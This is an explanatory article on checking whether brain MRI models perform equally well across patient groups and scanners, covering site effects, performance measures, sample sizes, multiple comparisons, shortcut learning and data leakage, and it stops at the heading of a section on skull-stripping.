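# Checking whether brain MRI models work equally well for different patients and scanners

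## How brain MRI models are built and tested

A brain MRI model is a program that learns from existing scans. It takes a magnetic resonance image of a person's head and returns a likely diagnosis, an estimate of age, the outline of a structure or a cleaner image. Developers usually report its performance as one average over all test cases. That average can be good even if the model performs worse for some patients or scans, such as women or scans from one maker's machines. A subgroup is a set of patients or scans that share an attribute such as sex, age band, ethnicity or scanner maker. A subgroup gap is the difference in a model's performance between two subgroups on a stated measure.

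### What a scan records, and what the scanner adds

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, disturbs the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue with radio pulses, and records the signal they give off. The nuclei then settle back at a rate that differs between tissues and is described by a time constant called T1. In a T1-weighted scan, the timing of the pulses makes these differences show up as brightness. Fatty white matter looks light, grey matter darker, and the fluid in and around the brain nearly black. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small blocks, called voxels, usually about a millimetre across. Radiologists call it structural MRI because it shows anatomy.

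Brightness in such an image has no fixed unit. It depends on the field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla on most hospital machines), the maker's hardware and software, and the protocol, meaning the pulse timings and voxel size the hospital has chosen. Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) point out in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* that two makers' machines can produce inconsistent images even when set to the same nominal parameters.

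Scanning the same people on several machines shows most clearly how much this matters. In *Volumetry of Selected Brain Regions*, Seehafer, Schmill and colleagues (2025) scanned ten healthy young adults on four machines at one German hospital within a day and measured their brains with mdbrain, a commercial program. The average whole-brain volume was 1,215 ml on a Philips 1.5 tesla machine and 1,313 ml on a Siemens machine of the same field strength, an 8% difference that is too large to be a real change within a day. The program also ranks each brain against healthy people of the same age, sex and head size, and the average rank was the 18th percentile on the Philips machine and the 65th on the Siemens. Measurements of the fluid-filled ventricles hardly changed between machines, because fluid is easy to tell from tissue. Machines from the same maker mostly agreed better than machines of the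 same field strength, but each machine ran its own routine protocol, so the study cannot separate the effect of the maker from that of the protocol.

The same caution applies to a larger comparison in older people. Buchanan, Muñoz Maniega and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of structural MRI brain measures between 1.5 and 3 T*, scanned 91 people aged about 82 on a 1.5 tesla GE machine and a 3 tesla Siemens one. Tissue volumes were roughly 6–11% higher at 3 tesla, but participants ranked in much the same order on both machines. For whole-brain measures, a simple regression removed most of the difference.

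Not every comparison finds a shift. *The efficacy of multisite MRI scanners for total brain volume measurements*, a 2026 study from Saudi Arabia, found that total brain volume differed by only 0.6% between 1.5 and 3 tesla. Studies probably disagree partly because they use different measuring software. In *Inter-scanner reproducibility of brain volumetry*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 people on GE, Siemens and Philips machines, all at 3 tesla. A person's regional volumes varied between scanners by 3.5% on average with one program, 9.6% with a second and 12.6% with a third (standard deviation divided by the mean). Differences between scans that come from the place, scanner or protocol rather than the brain are called site effects. Their size in one software pipeline is a poor guide to their size in another.

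### What the models do, and which ones hospitals use

Most brain MRI models do one of four tasks. A classifier sorts scans into categories, such as Alzheimer's disease and normal cognition, by producing a score that a decision threshold converts to a yes or no. A brain age model predicts a person's age from the scan, and researchers often treat a prediction well above the true age as a sign of poor brain health. A segmentation model labels each voxel as, for example, hippocampus, tumour or white matter, and counting the voxels with each label gives the volumes. A reconstruction model works at an earlier stage, turning the scanner's raw data into an image. It can do this with fewer measurements, which shortens the scan.

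Segmentation models are further into clinical use than other brain MRI models. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* lists marketed products, including NeuroQuant and Siemens's AI-Rad Companion, that measure brain regions and compare them with norms, and one that also reports a "brain aging status". Tools that mark lesions and track brain shrinkage in multiple sclerosis are also entering the market, according to the *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology*, which warns that real change in a patient's brain is often smaller than the measurement noise. Different products can also give different results for the same scan. *Comparative Analysis of Four Commercially Available Artificial Intelligence Software for Brain Volumetry* (Saltarelli, Di Cerbo and colleagues, 2026) ran four products on identical scans of 47 patients and found that their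 measurements were typically offset from each other by 20–40%. The average combined volume of the left and right hippocampi was 7.2 ml with one tool and 9.3 ml with another.

Scanner makers sell learned reconstruction with their machines, but disease prediction is less established in clinical use. One product, BrainSee, combines MRI with demographic and cognitive data to estimate how likely a patient with a particular form of mild memory impairment is to develop Alzheimer's dementia within five years. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes it as an aid to clinical assessment, not a stand-alone diagnostic or prognostic tool. Most of the classifiers and brain age models in the scientific literature remain research tools. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) puts radiology at 1,039 of the more than 1,300 AI devices on the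 FDA's list, but those radiology devices cover every part of the body.

### Training, testing and foundation models

Developers divide their labelled scans into three parts. They fit the network to the training set and use the validation set to make choices along the way, such as when to stop training. They then compute the final score on the test set, which comes from the same collection but was held out from the earlier steps.

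A person's scans must not appear in more than one part of the data. Many research volunteers return for repeat scans, and a network trained on one scan of a person may recognise that person, rather than the disease, when tested on another. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) checked for this overlap in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* when they set aside a fifth of their cases to test whether networks could tell sex and race from a scan.

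A harder test uses an external cohort, meaning cases from a different study or hospital. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) describes the FOMO25 challenge, which tested models this way. For spotting infarcts (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), entrants had 21 labelled cases from hospitals in India, and the organisers tested their models on 320 scans from Denmark.

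FOMO25 also compared two ways of building a model. The older way is to train one network for one task on labelled examples. The newer way is to pretrain a foundation model on many unlabelled scans, typically by having it fill in parts that the developers have blanked out or learn which images belong together. Developers then adapt it to several tasks using few labelled examples. In FOMO25, the best pretrained models beat networks trained from scratch, including those trained on data like the test data. Larger models did not reliably perform better.

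Developers have kept scaling up their pretraining data. The FOMO25 organisers supplied 60,529 scans for pretraining. BrainIAC, a foundation model from Mass General Brigham, used nearly 49,000 scans and handled seven tasks, according to Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* (2026). *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) presents Alcmaeon, pretrained on more than 425,000 MRI volumes and maps derived from them. *BrainDINO* (2026) describes a model pretrained on about 6.6 million two-dimensional slices. Its developers then froze the model and, for most tasks, trained only a small add-on with as little as 0.6% of the parameters. Such reuse makes subgroup checks more important, because a weakness in the shared part for one group of patients could affect every task built on it.

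### Measures of performance

In a hypothetical test set of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 400 without, a classifier flags 80 of those with the disease and 40 of those without. The first three rows of the table use these numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of diseased cases that the model flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of healthy cases that the model wrongly flags | 40 of 400, or 10% |
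| Balanced accuracy | Average of the proportions correctly classified in each class | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
| AUROC | Probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one | At 0.80, the diseased case scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs; guessing gives 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | Average size of the miss, ignoring its direction | Brain age misses of +3, −2 and +4 years average 3 years |
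| Dice overlap | Twice the shared volume, divided by the sum of the two volumes | Outlines of 100 and 80 voxels sharing 60 score 120/180 = 0.67 |

Plain accuracy overstates a model's performance when one class is rare, and balanced accuracy corrects for this. A program that called all 500 people healthy would have an accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Unlike the first three measures, AUROC does not depend on the decision threshold.

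Models can score poorly on clinical data. Among the FOMO25 entrants who pretrained only on the supplied scans, the best results were an AUROC of 0.79 for infarcts, a Dice overlap of 0.26 for meningiomas (tumours of the brain's lining) and a mean absolute error of 11 years for brain age. These models had very few labelled examples to learn from, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a model with many could perform.

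### The datasets that recur

Five collections supply much of the evidence on subgroup gaps, and none of them mirrors the patients of an ordinary hospital.

ADNI, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, follows older North American volunteers with normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's dementia. OASIS, from Washington University in St. Louis, is similar, and its third release, OASIS-3, is the most used here. Both include few Black participants. Achara and colleagues needed scans with race recorded, and used data from 658 White and 85 Black people in ADNI and 1,101 White and 198 Black people in OASIS-3. They excluded all other racial groups for lack of data. They set aside a fifth of the ADNI cases for testing, which included 17 Black participants, so classifying one of them differently would change that group's accuracy by about six percentage points. The samples were much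 more evenly split by sex, with 723 women and 922 men from ADNI and 722 women and 577 men from OASIS-3.

The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records and scans from Alzheimer's research centres across the United States. Its scans come from many machines and protocols, which makes it useful as an external cohort. Its volunteers are mostly White and unusually well educated.

UK Biobank is much larger, and its participants are mostly healthy. It recruited about half a million people aged 40 to 69 and later scanned many tens of thousands of them. They are healthier and better off than the British public, few belong to ethnic minorities, and few have dementia. The scans come from Siemens machines, and Warrington and colleagues note that the project originally developed its protocol for those machines. A model can therefore do very well on UK Biobank without having processed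 a GE or Philips image.

ABIDE, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, combines scans of autistic people and comparison subjects from many sites. Most participants are children or young adults, and the great majority are male.

### How chest X-rays put subgroup gaps on the agenda

Concern about these gaps reached medical imaging mainly through work on chest X-rays, for which public datasets contain hundreds of thousands of images. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases. They varied the share of women in the training data while keeping the number of images and of diseased cases equal. Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, networks did significantly worse on that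 sex than they did after balanced training. Networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex. The pattern held in a second dataset and with two other network designs. The paper also named ABIDE as a brain dataset that would be hard to balance by sex.

A year later Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied which patients a model wrongly labels healthy. They used three public datasets, separately and combined, with 707,626 images in total. They measured the false-positive rate for the label "no finding", so a false positive here is a sick person labelled healthy, the reverse of the usual sense. In the dataset with the fullest patient records, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those on Medicaid,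 the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The same groups had fewer false alarms of disease, which suggests that the models were biased towards labelling them healthy rather than simply making more errors of both kinds. In one of the three datasets, the models instead missed disease most often in men and patients over 80, though the figure for the over-80s was based on only 37 images.

Newer models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports a difference of around 20% in the same false-positive rate between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

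It is less clear how far the X-ray results apply to the brain. *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025) describes how researchers traced one gap between the sexes in an X-ray model's performance to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The model had used the drains as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. The gap disappeared once drains were equally common among the men and women in the test set. The same tutorial describes an experiment on Alzheimer's detection in ADNI, in which changing the proportion of women in the training data did not affect performance in either sex.

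## Choosing groups and measuring the gap between them

A model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of patients, so it can be high even when accuracy in a small group is low. Suppose a test set has 800 patients from one group, whom the model classifies with 95% accuracy, and 200 from another, whom it classifies with 75% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%. The model makes 40 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so a fifth of the patients account for more than half of the errors. A smaller group affects the average even less. If the second group made up only 50 of the 1,000 patients, overall accuracy would be 94%, even though accuracy in that group would still be 75%.

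Overall AUROC is not a weighted average of the AUROCs within each group, because it also compares diseased people in one group with healthy people in the other. It can therefore be higher or lower than both groups' AUROCs. For example, Alzheimer's disease is more common in old age, so a classifier that gives all older people higher scores will have a higher overall AUROC. It may still be poor at telling patients from healthy people of the same age.

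### Which groups to compare

Most audits of medical imaging models cover sex and race or ethnicity, and some cover age. Petersen and colleagues advise also comparing groups by technical properties of the recording, which in MRI would include the scanner's maker, its field strength and the protocol. They also recommend intersectional groups, which combine several attributes, such as women over 80. A model could do badly on older women and younger men but well on everyone else. Its averages for the two sexes and for the two age bands might then be equal, and only the combined groups would show the problem.

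Groups defined by several attributes at once quickly become small. Two sexes, four age bands, three scanner makers and two field strengths make 48 groups, so a test set of 1,000 patients would have about 21 in each on average. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) presents a software toolbox for comparing groups that lets the user set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine. Even groups defined by a single attribute can be small. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives an example from data on acute kidney injury, in which a random sample of 511 patients would include about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

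Merging small groups gives more stable estimates but can hide the differences an auditor is looking for. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) describes an analysis with only enough patients for three racial categories: White, Black and everyone else. The third category combined Asian and American Indian patients, so the analysis could not show any difference between their error rates.

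### Which measure to use

The table lists four measures of how evenly a model performs. The equalised-odds difference follows the definition in Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who tested their audit procedure, *KAISEN*, on synthetic patient records.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC gap | Difference between the AUROCs within each group | Unequal error rates at the threshold in use |
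| Equalised-odds difference | The larger of two gaps, in sensitivity and in false-positive rate, at one shared threshold | Gaps that would appear at another threshold |
| Calibration by group | Comparison of predicted risk with the observed frequency of disease in each group | Poor separation of diseased from healthy people |
| Worst group's score | Lowest score of any group on a chosen measure | How much better the other groups do |

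A model is calibrated within a group if its risk estimates match the actual rate of disease among the people who receive them. For example, about 30% of the group's members who are given a 30% risk should have the disease. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) uses a looser definition, which requires only that the group's average predicted risk match its overall rate of disease. A model can meet this looser definition even if it overestimates the risk for some members and underestimates it for others.

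Developers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort patients into bins by predicted risk, find the absolute difference between predicted and observed risk in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of patients. Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing this number between groups of different sizes, because chance alone inflates it in small groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten patients a risk of 20% each. The observed proportion with the disease will differ from 20% by almost 10 percentage points on average. With 1,000 such patients, the average difference will be about 1 point. The *meval* toolbox includes a version of the measure that corrects for this inflation.

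Accuracy has a different weakness because it depends on how common the disease is. If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in two groups, its accuracy is 85% where half the people are ill and 89% where a tenth are. In Sutariya and Petersen's study of skin lesion photographs, accuracy differed significantly between groups but AUROC did not. The difference in accuracy apparently arose mostly because malignant lesions were more common in some groups. Comparisons between age groups in dementia research have the same problem.

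No model can be expected to satisfy every measure at once, because many fairness criteria are mathematically incompatible, as Neher and Wolfson (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*. In the accuracy example, the two groups have identical error rates, but a positive result is correct 89% of the time in the group where half the people are ill and only 47% of the time in the group where a tenth are. Making positive results equally reliable in both groups would require unequal error rates. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) reports a related problem, in which a model with no information on group membership was miscalibrated for subgroups when people with the same inputs had different outcome rates depending on their group.

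The choice of metric depends on what doctors do with the output. For a sepsis alarm, one of several hospital uses they consider, Roy and colleagues prioritize the missed-case rate at a fixed rate of alarms, because a late alarm can be fatal, while a false one mainly takes up time and attention. By the same reasoning, sensitivity should matter most for a brain MRI tool that moves possible strokes up a radiologist's reading list, and calibration should matter most for one that gives patients their probability of developing dementia.

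The worst group's score helps identify models that perform equally but poorly across groups. A model with 74% accuracy in both groups has no gap, but it is less accurate for both than a model with 95% accuracy in one group and 75% in the other.

### Equal AUROC, unequal sensitivity

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks people within a group, while sensitivity also depends on where their scores fall relative to the threshold. In this invented example, every score in group B is 25 points lower than its counterpart in group A, and the model classifies a scan as positive at 50 or above.

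| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of five diseased people | 90, 80, 70, 60, 40 | 65, 55, 45, 35, 15 |
| Scores of five healthy people | 55, 45, 35, 30, 25 | 30, 20, 10, 5, 0 |
| AUROC | 23 of 25 pairs, or 0.92 | 23 of 25 pairs, or 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at 50 | 4 of 5, or 80% | 2 of 5, or 40% |
| False-positive rate at 50 | 1 of 5, or 20% | 0 of 5, or 0% |

The model separates diseased from healthy people equally well in both groups, but it misses three of the five diseased people in group B and only one in group A. Setting group B's threshold to 25 would give both groups the same error rates. If the AUROCs differed, no choice of threshold would make the model separate diseased from healthy people equally well in both groups.

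### How uncertain a gap is

Suppose a model detects disease in 45 of 50 diseased patients in one group and 39 of 50 in another. The sensitivities are 90% and 78%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary from one sample of patients to another, is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 50 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 50) = 0.072, or 7.2 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from about −2 to 26 points. The data are compatible with no gap or with one twice as large as observed.

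Only diseased patients count towards sensitivity. If a fifth of the people in a test set have the disease, each group needs 250 people to include 50 diseased patients. The smaller group also limits how precisely the gap can be measured. If the group with 78% sensitivity stayed at 50 diseased patients and the other grew indefinitely, the interval for the gap would still run from about 0.5 to 23.5 percentage points.

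The formula above, known as the Wald method, is the simplest, but it can fail in small samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared ways of calculating intervals by simulating test sets from the results of real models on 24 imaging tasks. For accuracy, the Wald method performed poorly, while an alternative called the Wilson interval was reliable with as few as ten cases. The choice makes little difference in our example, where combining two Wilson intervals gives −3 to 26 points. In the same study, getting an interval 5 points wide in total typically took about 1,000 test cases for balanced accuracy and more for AUROC. Segmentation took far fewer, about 250 for the average Dice overlap, probably because each scan contributes many voxels to the score rather than one right or wrong answer.

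An auditor can work out in advance how many patients a comparison needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that, for two groups of equal size, comes to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)) / d²

Here n is the number of diseased patients per group, s₁ and s₂ are the expected sensitivities, and d is the gap between them. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of reporting a false one. For sensitivities of 90% and 78%, n is about 143. For a gap half as large, 90% against 84%, n is about 490. The 85 Black participants in Achara and colleagues' ADNI sample are too few to detect either gap reliably. Tests of commercial products need just as many patients as other tests.

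A comparison with too few patients will often miss a real gap, and this is easily mistaken for evidence that the model works equally well across groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a test with an artificial gap of 15 points, in which the method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup size was 5 and in about 95% when it was 120. The paper recommends calling an undetected gap "unresolved" and reporting the raw difference, its interval, the group sizes and the smallest gap that the test could have found. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) similarly attributes its own wide, overlapping intervals to samples that were too small to settle the matter, and does not treat them as evidence that the groups fared equally.

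### What happens when there are many groups

With enough comparisons, some gaps will look real by chance. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level on a model with no gaps, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real gap. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, requires the smallest of 20 p-values to fall below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. These stricter thresholds reduce the power to detect real gaps. At the strictest one, detecting the 12-point gap would take about 270 diseased patients per group instead of 143.

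Running fewer tests reduces this problem. Comparing each of 48 groups with every other takes 1,128 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group once, with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. For example, they would compare women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the groups that stand out are the most likely to have done so by chance.

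Small groups remain a problem even after corrections. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) examines which patients receive conflicting predictions from clinical models that perform about equally well overall. For that question, 75% of groups defined by one attribute had adequate statistical power, compared with 31% of groups defined by two attributes and none of the groups defined by three.

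Auditors often summarise the differences between many groups as the best group's score minus the worst group's. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this measured gap is larger than the true gap on average. Each group's measured score is its true score plus some luck, so picking the highest and lowest tends to pick a lucky group and an unlucky one. If the true sensitivity is 80% in every group and each group has 50 diseased patients, the expected gap is about 6 points with two groups, 13 with five and 17 with ten. An audit by ten age bands would therefore tend to find a bigger gap than an audit by sex, even if the model worked equally well for every group.

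Lum and colleagues propose measuring the variance of the scores across groups and subtracting the part due to sampling error, which is the average of the groups' squared standard errors. The usual way to calculate an interval for this quantity is the bootstrap, which recalculates it many times on patients drawn at random from the original sample, with repeats allowed. This redrawing adds sampling error of its own. In simulations with 100 equally performing groups of 50 people, nominal 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero when the researchers subtracted only the original sampling error. When they also subtracted the error from redrawing, the intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. On US census data, the second correction removed what had looked like clear differences by race and age in a model's true-positive rate.

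### Is the gap in the ranking or at the threshold?

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this question so far in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They built 133 classifiers by fitting a simple model to the frozen features of 13 public image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers). Of the classifiers, 117 were for detecting 13 findings in chest X-rays, eight for skin cancer and eight for glaucoma in retinal images. They used 702,206 images from ten public datasets. None of the classifiers were for brain MRI, where a change of scanner might similarly shift scores past a threshold.

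The researchers set one threshold per classifier for everyone, chosen to catch 80% of the positive images in the validation data. They measured the gap between groups in AUROC, sensitivity and false-positive rate as the highest group value minus the lowest. To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, they resampled the test patients 1,000 times and recorded how far each group's value moved from its original one. They counted a gap as significant if chance rarely produced one as large, after correcting for the number of models.

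Race was on record at two US hospitals, and the table gives the results for the 117 chest X-ray models in each.

| Race gap within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 | 0 |
| Models with a significant false-positive gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median false-positive gap | 12 points | 6 points |
| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
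| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |

In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the fewest false positives also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Groups whose scores differ by a shift, as in the invented example, should show this pattern. The pattern was much weaker in CheXpert, where it appeared in 48 models compared with 39 expected by chance. The main result held in another 299 chest X-ray models, including some whose encoders were trained on racially balanced data. It also held when the encoder was an untrained network with random weights, so the encoder's training data cannot be the whole explanation.

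The finding about false positives is solid, but the zeros for AUROC are weaker evidence than they appear. Lotfinia and colleagues checked their test by adding random noise to one group's scores. When the noise brought the typical AUROC gap to 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time, and at 0.078 it did so 64% of the time. The test could therefore have missed moderate gaps in ranking. The researchers also did not try separate thresholds, so the study does not show whether these would remove the gaps without harming anyone.

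However, AUROC differed significantly between age bands within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. This is a reason for caution about brain MRI, where age changes how the brain looks and adjusting a threshold may not be enough.

When the researchers pooled data from the two hospitals, 40 models showed a significant race gap in AUROC that was not significant within either hospital. The hospitals had different mixes of patients, so a difference between hospitals could look like a difference between races. However, splitting the data makes the test less sensitive. AUROC also differed by type of health insurance in 59 models, but in none when the researchers compared patients in the same age band.

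The researchers also measured what happens when an auditor treats several images of one person as if they came from different people. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so any remaining gap was due to chance. Treating images as independent produced a "significant" false-positive gap in 52% of tests, compared with 5% when they resampled whole patients. Auditors could easily make the same mistake with brain MRI collections such as ADNI, which include repeat scans.

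### Groups that nobody labelled

An auditor can only compare groups that someone has recorded, but a model may do badly on scans with a particular implant or artefact that isn't labelled in the dataset. Auditors can look for such cases using subgroup discovery, in which an algorithm sorts the images into clusters and the auditor measures the model's performance in each.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records. They first trained a network to recognise an enlarged heart. They then described each image by the score the network gave it and the features extracted by CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text. A clustering algorithm used both descriptions to form 15 groups from the validation images, without access to the diagnoses, and then assigned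 each of the 22,281 test images to one of these groups. The researchers compared each group with all the other images and checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in it.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Range of sensitivity | 0.10–0.98 | 0.39–0.60 |
| Range of AUROC | 0.67–0.89 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 | 8 |

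Some clusters made clinical sense. One with a sensitivity of only 0.10 contained many men with a high body mass index. In another, with an accuracy of 0.76, the researchers noticed many pacemakers. They retrained the network to do better on that cluster, and balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, though only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers. To test the method on a case with a known answer, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, and the clusters separated all four combinations.

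However, the comparison with recorded groups makes the method look better than it is. The clustering used the network's own scores, so it could group high-scoring images together. At a fixed threshold, such a cluster will almost inevitably have high sensitivity and many false positives. The worst cluster fit this pattern, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) of 0.02. It was also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other images. The share of patients with an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across the clusters, which alone would make their accuracies vary.

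The clusters also depend on the tools used to find them. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the gaps were about as large, but four of the 15 clusters were now linked to lung disease, up from none. Several clusters had no clear explanation. Two of them looked alike on every recorded attribute but still differed by 24 points in sensitivity. A cluster is therefore a lead to follow up by looking at the images. Petersen and colleagues describe a case where this worked. Researchers looked through clusters from a model for detecting collapsed lung tissue and suspected that heart monitor cables affected its performance. They then labelled the images in the best- and worst-performing clusters of patients without the condition, and found cables in 90% of the images in the best cluster and 5% in the worst.

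Clustering cannot reveal errors in the diagnoses themselves. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in one group, the dataset will list some sick people in that group as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistake will score well in that group on every measure described here.

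## Why a held-out test set can miss a gap

Developers usually create a held-out test set by splitting one collection at random. Besides any wrong diagnoses, the test cases then share the training cases' scanners, recruitment rules, and accidental links between scanner and disease. A model that relies on such a link will do well on the test but may fail at a hospital where the link is absent.

### How a shortcut survives a random split

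The problem often starts with recruitment. Suppose most of the patients in a dataset come from a memory clinic with a GE scanner, and most of the healthy people come from a university department that advertises for volunteers and has a Siemens scanner. A GE scan is then more likely than a Siemens scan to show someone who is ill.

During training, the network adjusts its weights in whatever way reduces its errors on the labelled scans. Using the size of the hippocampus reduces these errors, but so does using any trace that the GE machine leaves in the image, and the training procedure does not distinguish between the two. Networks can find such traces. In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained a network that identified the correct site out of 41 for 85% of scans, even after they had matched the images' brightness.

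A random split preserves the link between scanner and diagnosis in the test set. If 80% of the GE scans in the full collection show patients, about 80% of those in a large random test set will too. The scanner's trace in the images therefore helps the model as much in testing as it did in training. A bigger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same inflated score.

### A worked example with two sites

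Suppose two hospitals each contribute brain scans from 1,000 people to a dataset. At hospital A, 80% have the disease, and at hospital B, 20% do. The developers hold out a random fifth for testing, or about 200 people from each hospital. Their model uses only differences between the scanners, so it classifies everyone from hospital A as ill and everyone from hospital B as healthy. They then test it on 200 people at a new hospital, where half are ill and the scanner resembles hospital A's.

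| | Site A | Site B | Whole test set | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 160 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 200 of 400 | 100 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the new scanner resembled site B's instead, the model would classify everyone as healthy, and its accuracy would again be 50%. The developers would not have found this problem by checking balanced accuracy, because it is also 80% on the whole test set.

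A subgroup table comparing the two sites in the same test set would reveal this shortcut if it included sensitivity, which differs by 100 percentage points, or the AUROC within each site, which is no better than guessing. It would miss the shortcut if it reported only accuracy, which is the same at both sites.

A table by sex might show no gap in sensitivity. If men and women are equally common at both sites and equally likely to be ill, sensitivity is 80% for each. If instead three-quarters of the people at site A are men and three-quarters at site B are women, the model would detect 120 of 130 ill men (92%) and only 40 of 70 ill women (57%). An auditor would then find a large gap between the sexes that was caused by the scanner. The gap would disappear at the new hospital, because the model would call everyone there ill.

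Real collections can come close to this example. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* (2018) used two multi-site collections in which some sites had contributed mostly patients and others mostly healthy people. It compared a model trained on structural and functional scans (functional MRI tracks brain activity over time) with one trained only on site names. For attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the scan model was 67.4% accurate and the site model 66.0%. For autism, in the ABIDE collection, the figures were 64.3% and 55.0%. The paper calls the scan models' accuracies "much higher", which is fair for autism but not for ADHD. Still, the similar ADHD scores do not prove that the scan model relied on the site.

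### Small groups and repeated scans

A held-out test set can also miss a gap because it contains too few members of a group. Splitting a collection makes a small group smaller, as with the 17 Black participants in the ADNI test set described earlier. If a group makes up 1% of a large collection and the developers draw 225 people for testing, they should expect about two members of the group and have about a 10% chance of getting none (0.99²²⁵). A subgroup table that gives the number of cases in each group will reveal the shortage, but it cannot show whether there is a gap. If the collection has no members of the group, the table will have no row for them, just as a table for a UK Biobank test set has no row for GE scanners.

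Single-scanner datasets have a similar weakness. *Harmonization for Parkinson's Disease Multi-Dataset T1 MRI Morphometry Classification* warns that a classifier trained on a small enough one can get perfect scores that may not hold in larger cohorts.

The third failure is data leakage, which Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning*, define as any use of information from the test set in training. In brain MRI it can easily happen when developers split a collection by scan instead of by person. Suppose they randomly assign 70% of the scans to the training set. If one of a person's six scans is in the test set, the probability that none of the other five is in the training set is about 0.3⁵, or 0.2%. Almost every such test scan would therefore show a brain that the network had already processed in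 training, usually with the same diagnosis.

Leakage can hide a gap that a subgroup table would otherwise show. For example, a model might correctly classify 80% of new people in one group and 60% in another. If it recognises the person in 90% of the test scans and repeats the diagnosis from training, its accuracy rises to 98% in the first group (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 80%) and 96% in the second. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2. If one group has fewer repeat scans, leakage will raise its accuracy less, which could create a gap that would not exist for new patients. The table would not reveal the leak, so an auditor has to compare the lists of participants in the training and test sets.

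### The skull-stripping study

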